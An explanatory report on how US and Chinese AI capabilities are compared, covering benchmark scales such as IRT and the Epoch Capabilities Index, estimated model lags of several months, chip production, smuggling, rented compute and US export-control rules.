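# Comparing national AI capabilities, and what a lead means for safety and arms control

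## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Comparisons of national AI capabilities estimate which countries can build and use the most powerful AI, and by what margin. They mostly concern the United States and China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on models, chips and data centres, places both far ahead of every other country. American officials, executives and researchers use these comparisons when they argue about whether to sell chips to China, regulate American companies, slow AI development or negotiate with Beijing. Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models about six to nine months behind the best American ones. How much that gap matters depends on what "the lead" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

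### The basic terms

The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from text and code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds data to the model, and a procedure adjusts the weights until the output improves. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. Training uses processing power, and so does each request.

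A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached, so a model can fall behind the frontier without getting worse. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third in the world that month on an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

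Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Chips differ in power, so analysts often convert them into equivalents of one product, the H100 made by the American company Nvidia. Training has two stages, and both use compute. In pre-training, developers train the model on a large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, they improve it with more specialised data and practice at tasks. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. This shift matters for comparing countries because Chinese and American companies pre-train on largely the same internet, but China's industry for post-training data is, in Qian's account, at a much earlier stage.

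An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, while the leading American ones mostly do not. A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, points out that Kimi K3 is too large for a laptop and needs a data centre with sophisticated chips, almost all of which come from American firms. He adds that a user who has the weights can fairly easily remove the developer's safeguards.

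Distillation is training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, with or without permission. The developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies distill their own large models to make smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, a figure that 80,000 Hours repeats in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

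Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked China from getting the best chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The controls work through licences, and the US government loosens and tightens them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls by restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It issued that rule on the day President Trump left for a trip on which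 he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

### Four things called "the lead"

A country can lead in AI by having the best model, the resources to build the next one, or the economy or armed forces that make the most use of AI. Qian similarly distinguishes frontier capability from its "upstream" inputs (talent, electricity, data) and its "downstream" uses, and argues that much of the confusion in Washington comes from treating them as the same thing.

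The lead in models is the easiest to quantify. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, and late in 2026 it gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, and 47 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese one. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. A small part of the gap comes from the choice of tests, because the firm had recently changed its method and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added.

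The resources needed to build the next model include chips, electricity, data, skilled people and money, and a country can have plenty of one but too little of another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The United States has far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. For frontier models, China's shortage of chips matters more than its surplus of electricity. Cheap power helps a Chinese company run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that it cannot make up for a lack of chips. The United States also has an advantage in money, since China's six leading AI companies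 together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Ranking countries by AI use across the economy, which economists call diffusion, gives a quite different order. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates came first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI. The United States, which has the best model, came 21st, with 31.3%. In the next quarter, the United States was still 21st, while the Emirati share had risen to 73.3%.

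Microsoft's ranking uses anonymised usage data, corrected for factors such as internet access and the market share of devices. It covers people's use of generative AI services but not national expertise or company investment, as ETN explains in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the second-quarter figures. It also omits some newer services, and their inclusion in the next edition should raise China's figure in particular.

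China's position on use is therefore disputed. The Freedom Frequency essay credits Beijing with better coordinated efforts to spread AI throughout the economy and with a deliberate focus on manufacturing. A *Foreign Affairs* article, as summarised by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, argues the opposite. It says that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, that the American market for business software is about ten times larger, and that small Chinese hospitals which tried to adopt the DeepSeek model lacked the information systems to supply it with data. Neither side is measuring what Microsoft measures, since a country where many people use chatbots may have few factories that run on AI, or the reverse.

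Military use is the hardest of the four to observe because armed forces keep much of it secret. A lead in the other three also does not guarantee a lead in military use. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls dominance at the frontier "essential but insufficient". It argues that most discoveries will come from private companies and academic researchers and will spread quickly to rivals, so a government has only a short time to turn them into security capabilities before others do.

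### Companies, not countries, build the models

Companies, not governments, built the models at the top of these rankings. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. In China, they are large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). A "national" lead is therefore a lead held by firms under a government's jurisdiction. The government can tax those firms, regulate them, buy from them and restrict what they export, but it cannot automatically use what they make.

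American chip export rules assign a firm to a country by its headquarters. In May guidance, BIS (2026) applied its chip licence requirement to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a group of countries that includes China. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. A licence officer can classify firms this way, but the rule leaves much unclear for anyone comparing national capabilities.

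How much a model adds to a country's lead depends on how the lead is measured, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot, a Beijing company, developed the model. The White House says that Moonshot trained it in Thailand on banned American chips, with data it took illicitly from American labs. Moonshot then published the weights, so a company in Ohio or an intelligence service in a third country can run the same model if it has the chips. K3 therefore counts towards China's position in a table of the best models, but it hardly counts as a capability that China has and others lack. A closed model can count as such a capability because its developer can withhold it from users abroad.

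Foreign data centres make it harder to compare countries' computing resources. A company can rent chips anywhere, and export rules long covered where chips were shipped but largely not who used them remotely. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. ChinaTalk, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the estimated share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

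The November 2026 rule addresses this practice by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Chips already in place may also need a new authorisation if the data centre changes whom it serves, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule as BIS first issued it did not cover Chinese firms renting chips in data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expected BIS to clarify the point. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, defends the earlier absence of these restrictions as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese customers away from China's own chipmakers and potentially let Washington see the data passing through friendly countries.

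Because of such arrangements, estimates of national compute depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. China has about 10% of the total by location, as above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. (The two estimates also cover different periods, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.) Ownership is an imperfect guide for American companies too, since OpenAI and Anthropic run mainly on chips that other companies own. Published ratios of American to Chinese compute therefore range from seven to one in The Freedom Frequency to sixteen to one in 80,000 Hours.

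Unreleased models add uncertainty that better counting cannot remove. Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, but a developer may keep a stronger one in house for months to check it for dangers, save compute or use it for its own research. The gap between two countries' best public models can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their best models overall.

### Agreements between rivals

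Part of the debate about the lead in AI is about what two rivals might agree to, and it uses terms from the study of nuclear weapons. One of these terms, arms control, means an agreement between rivals to limit, or be open about, weapons or dangerous technology. The rivals do not have to be friends or disarm, and the agreement can be as modest as a cap on numbers or a duty to announce tests.

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Without it, a party that complies may fall behind one that cheats. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy without leaving anything to photograph. Chips and data centres are easier to find and count, so proposals for verifying limits on AI often start with them.

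In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. AI could plausibly create such a dilemma. The United States restricts chip exports to keep a lead that it regards as protective. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has named Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as examples of how AI could make software weaknesses easier to find and exploit.

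### The main camps

One camp in the United States wants to widen the lead and then use it for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. For that reason, several people Qian met in Washington want stricter export controls and measures against distillation.

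Others want to win the race and avoid any slowdown, since a pause by one side would give the other time to gain ground. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Others want the United States and China to negotiate now, however far ahead one of them is, arguing that an AI system nobody can control would endanger both countries. Writers in American foreign-policy journals have called on the two governments to manage the technology together.

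The Chinese government sees the American controls as an attempt to contain China's development in the name of security. Its leaders call for faster progress and technological self-reliance at home, and for a global framework to govern AI and control its risks.

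## How is the gap between US and Chinese models measured?

Published estimates of the American lead range from a few weeks to about a year. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) contrasted David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months with Stanford University's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. Estimates differ partly because analysts choose different tests, combine the scores in different ways, and report the result in different units, such as points, percentages or time.

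### From test scores to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 58 problems from a school mathematics tournament or 489 faults in real software projects. Each benchmark covers only some skills, and few models have taken all of them, so an overall comparison has to combine incomplete results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, does this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that comes from human exams. IRT estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. It gives a model a high ability estimate if the model solves tasks that most others fail, and it rates a task as difficult if only models with high ability solve it.

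GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero.

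CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 200-point lead is half that, so it multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.16. If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and the stronger model's odds are about 3.16 to 1, which is a success rate of about 76%. The same 200-point lead corresponds to a success rate of about 97% on a task the weaker model solves 90% of the time, and about 26% on one it solves 10% of the time.

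CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, with one number per model and one per task, because it is easy to use and predicts results well. This version assumes that all skills rise together, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long programming jobs gets a middling ability score that describes neither skill accurately.

The other widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks "into a single capability scale" (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). It rests on the same theory but uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar strength. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

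### From points to months

Points mean little to most readers, so analysts convert them into time. For each country, CAISI fits a straight trend line through only the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with o1, the OpenAI model that began the current generation of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

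In May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 scored 800 points, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, because V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

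Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The measured gap had shrunk by two months since May, but CAISI had also changed the tests. The V4 evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The tests that CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning. Part of the apparent gain may come from dropping a subject in which Chinese models did badly.

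Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. In an analysis from around the end of 2025, it found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch later found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure is easy to confuse with the US-China gap because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, but it compares two ways of releasing a model.

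All of these lags are less precise than they sound. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch gave it 151.6 points, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put K2.6 behind GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and a score at the top would put it ahead of every American model on sale that day. The gap is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because the American scores have nearly the same lopsided intervals. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the scale itself and to shift all the models' scores together.

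### Why percentages mislead

Stanford's AI Index put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%, and many people took this to mean that the race was nearly level. The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the one they prefer. The best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one, and both were rated around 1,450 to 1,500. Dividing the 39-point gap by a rating in that range gives about 2.7%.

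Dividing the lead by the score is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The same lead would be about 9% if the leaderboard's designers had set all scores 1,000 points lower, and 1.6% if they had set them 1,000 points higher. In the formula for such ratings, 400 points again stand for ten times the odds, so a 39-point lead gives odds of 1.25 to 1, which means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead in how much people like the answers. It is weak evidence about ability on long programming or research tasks, which casual chatbot users rarely set.

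The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar percentage from October. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by just 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. These scores have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling of 100, so the differences between the leading models have to shrink as they approach it. The DeepSeek model lost 14% more points than the Anthropic model (18.9 against 16.6). Lea cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Seven weeks later, the same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index, with newer models and different tests, put the best Chinese model 28% behind.

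Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the ECI has consistently shown China well behind, yet talk of China "catching up" has continued. She attributes this talk mainly to American anxiety about losing a race. Percentages like these probably help sustain it, since anyone who wants to believe the lead has vanished can quote them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Even when people measure the gap in months, the result depends on how they define it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many concluded that China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

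*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, estimates the gap in several ways and distinguishes two kinds. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current capability. The first is calculated from existing scores, which may contain errors, while the second is a forecast.

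The gap in months can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forward, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scores 160 and has been gaining 12 points a year, while the follower scores 154. The leader was at 154 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap is eight months if the follower gains 9 points a year, and four months if it gains 18.

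Even the backward-looking gap is awkward to compute, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Counting from the last American model that scored below the Chinese one makes the gap too long, while counting from the first that scored above it makes the gap too short. Fitting trend lines avoids this choice but hides sudden changes in the pace of progress. scaling01 reports both the range between the two estimates and the trend.

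On the Artificial Analysis index, the backward-looking gap for K3 was about 1.5 months, or 2.9 months using the trend lines. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. That put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months using the trend lines.

The two indexes differ so much because they weight the tests differently. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, and 58% of the total goes to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over several steps. The ECI derives each benchmark's influence from the results. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness, while the ECI measures general capability. For example, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on a set of hard mathematical problems called FrontierMath, but it was level with the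 best American model at writing efficient code for AI chips.

The analyst's own preliminary estimate of K3's ECI score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. It was based partly on scores that Moonshot had published itself. The top of the interval equals Epoch's score for GPT-5.5, which was released less than three months before K3. The gap could therefore be much smaller than five months, even under the same definition.

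Projecting when Chinese models will match an existing US model gives the longest gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 estimated one of 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend line is steeper and reaches it in December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The gap on the Chinese trend line is slightly less than eight months if counted from K3's release in July.

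Two people could therefore have quoted the same analysis in July 2026, one saying that China was six weeks behind and the other that it was 11 months behind. The backward-looking gap is useful for judging what Chinese companies can already do. Estimating how long an American capability will stay exclusive requires the forward-looking gap, which is uncertain.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

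GLM-5.2 caused a similar stir a month before K3. Axios reported that it matched models like Opus 4.8 in agentic work, and Z.ai placed its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The scores that CAISI measured, in per cent, show where that holds:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
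| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The four models are practically level in mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of the two tests. But all four are close to full marks, so these tests no longer show which model is better. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. The measured gap therefore depends on the choice of test, ranging from negligible in the first three rows to very large in the last.

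PortBench, unlike the mathematics tests, requires long, independent work and uses tasks that CAISI has never published, so no developer can train a model on them. The scores do not show which of these differences matters more. SWE-Bench Verified also involves work on real software, but it is public and the gap on it is smaller, which suggests that secrecy matters. But in the V4 evaluation, the Chinese model scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on a public set of hacking challenges, a test that CAISI notes DeepSeek had not included in its own report. Whether developers advertise their scores on a test may therefore matter more than whether the test is public.

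The same pattern appeared before GLM-5.2. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics competition (93.1 against 91.8) and within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge. On software repair, it scored 56.2, below GPT-5 (63.0) and Anthropic's Opus 4 (66.7), which was then nearly six months old.

Developers prefer tests that suit their models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as models that were two months old, but CAISI found that it was comparable to models that were eight months old. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, 24 covered images or agentic tasks, and scaling01 found none on long documents, serious mathematics or safety-relevant subjects such as biology.

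### Objections from both sides

CAISI is hardly neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it describes itself as a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It could favour tests on which American models do well, and nobody outside the agency can check PortBench.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the gap. CAISI says it chose its tests for V4 in advance rather than by their results. It gave five subjects equal weight, and the tests within each subject equal weight, so PortBench made up only about a tenth of V4's result. ARC-AGI-2, the other test with non-public tasks, counted for more, but it belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation. Epoch, which has no such mandate, found an average gap of seven months. Its agreement with CAISI is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent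 because they use related methods and some of the same public benchmarks.

Another complaint is that CAISI tested American models in a form the public does not get. In its capability tests for GLM-5.2, it switched off their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests. CAISI did this to measure the most that each model can do, but it left in place the refusals that developers train into all the models. The choice favours the American models mainly in cyber tasks, where filters would otherwise stop them. It can hardly explain the gap on PortBench, since rewriting an ordinary program does not look dangerous. Leaving the filters off is better for comparing what two countries possess, while scores with the filters on are more useful to a customer choosing a product.

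The Chinese models may also have been tested under less favourable conditions. Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. CAISI ran all the models with the same general-purpose agent software and the same budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The limit for PortBench was one million tokens, with most of the input counted at a steep discount. According to scaling01, K3 needs more tokens than American models to reach an answer, and if that is true of Chinese models in general, a fixed budget puts them at a disadvantage. It is debatable whether that is unfair, because a country short of chips can generate fewer tokens, so a model that needs more of them really is less useful to it.

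CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two question-and-answer tests, but this does not rule out that GLM-5.2 would do better at long tasks with software made for it. American models might also do better under more generous conditions. scaling01 argues that most benchmarks stop well short of any model's best performance because of cost, and that this makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

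Training aimed at public tests also makes the lead look smaller, if Chinese companies do more of it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American scores are therefore inflated too. The article still predicts that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, will be narrower than its American rivals. The two indexes partly support this. Since the autumn of 2025, Chinese models have risen faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index but have not closed the gap on the ECI. scaling01 suspects that the causes are training towards well-known tests, distillation, and the fact that following is easier than leading, but concedes that the period is short and the number of models small.

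Unreleased models are the hardest part of the gap to measure. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would raise the forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12. It would leave K3's backward-looking gap unchanged, because K3 had not reached the level of Mythos Preview. scaling01 adds that American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide another month of their lead. Government can also delay a release. In June, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chinese companies may hold back strong models as well, and outsiders know even less about those. Comparisons by release date probably understate the American lead a little, but no public evidence shows by how much.

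### The standings at the end of 2026

Most estimates from November and December 2026 put China six to seven months behind the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives that range, and 80,000 Hours writes that the best Chinese models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that also found a gap of six or seven months. These figures may not be independent, since at least one comes from Epoch and the others may too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. The nine-month gap in the Tom's Hardware article is a projection of what could happen if new restrictions on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back.

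One careful count finds a much smaller gap. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He uses the first version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index throughout so that old and new models stay comparable. For each open-weight model, he looks for an earlier closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it. The original K3 had been 95 days behind, about twice what scaling01 found on a different Artificial Analysis index.

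Raschka's method tends to produce short gaps because he counts from a model that had already reached or passed the score in question. An unreleased American model may have reached that score somewhat earlier. Chinese models had also looked closest on an Artificial Analysis index in July, so the tests probably account for part of the difference from the six-to-seven-month estimates.

A backward-looking gap also grows by a day each day until the trailing side releases a better model. K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368. How soon a Chinese model will match that score depends on chips, money and access to American models.

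## Will the American lead last?

Recent forecasts, such as the nine-month projection in Tom's Hardware, show the American lead growing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also expects a wider gap in the near term, although he thinks the Chinese industry could become harder to restrict over time. These forecasts are based on Chinese companies' access to chips and to the outputs of American models, both of which have recently become harder to get. Talent, electricity and data probably matter less over the next year or two, and money matters mainly because it buys chips.

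### Chips made in China

Developers improve models by using compute for larger training runs, experiments to find which methods work, and post-training. They also need chips to serve customers, so a company short of chips has to choose between revenue and research.

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, and the United States has 72%. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on a sample of known computing clusters, put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but the difference in coverage means the two figures do not show a decline. To keep its share, China has to expand as fast as everyone else, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

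China's own factories are far from that pace. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, also has only roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1–2% of American production.

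The immediate bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes that year use Chinese-made memory. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, it would produce the equivalent of around one million Nvidia H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory production is rising quickly, but by 2028 the weakness of the processors will matter more than the memory shortage. China cannot buy the best machines for printing circuits, so its factories fit about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier does.

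Even under generous assumptions, Huawei would produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If Chinese memory production expanded very rapidly, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. China has other chip designers, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

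Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard one, but data moves less freely across such a large system. Training also requires tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for long periods, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

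Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, by contrast, assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. It measures compute by the electricity the chips draw, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures unless China also imports many chips or its production grows very fast after 2028.

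### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip from an older generation than its best. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029. The January 2026 licensing rule capped shipments to China at half of what American customers bought and required outside testing of the chips.

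US-approved H200 chips did not flood into China, mainly because Beijing did not want them to. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that Chinese authorities had not allowed domestic AI companies to buy the chips. By November, some Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each, but around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia stopped its shipments in November without saying why.

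China's shortage is therefore partly its government's choice. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which reduces their capability now in exchange for independence later. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that American controls had encouraged this policy. Domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Chan concluded that the controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Epoch AI's projections are compatible with that view if the long-run benefit to China's industry comes after 2030.

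Smuggling has made up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Some of the chips may have come through Malaysia. Epoch AI notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If chips rented abroad add another fifth of China's compute, as in ChinaTalk's illustrative estimate, nearly half may have come through channels that Washington is trying to close.

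The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is the latest attempt. It requires a licence, which the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses is not a ban. The requirement also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. Some operators that already serve such companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will decide case by case.

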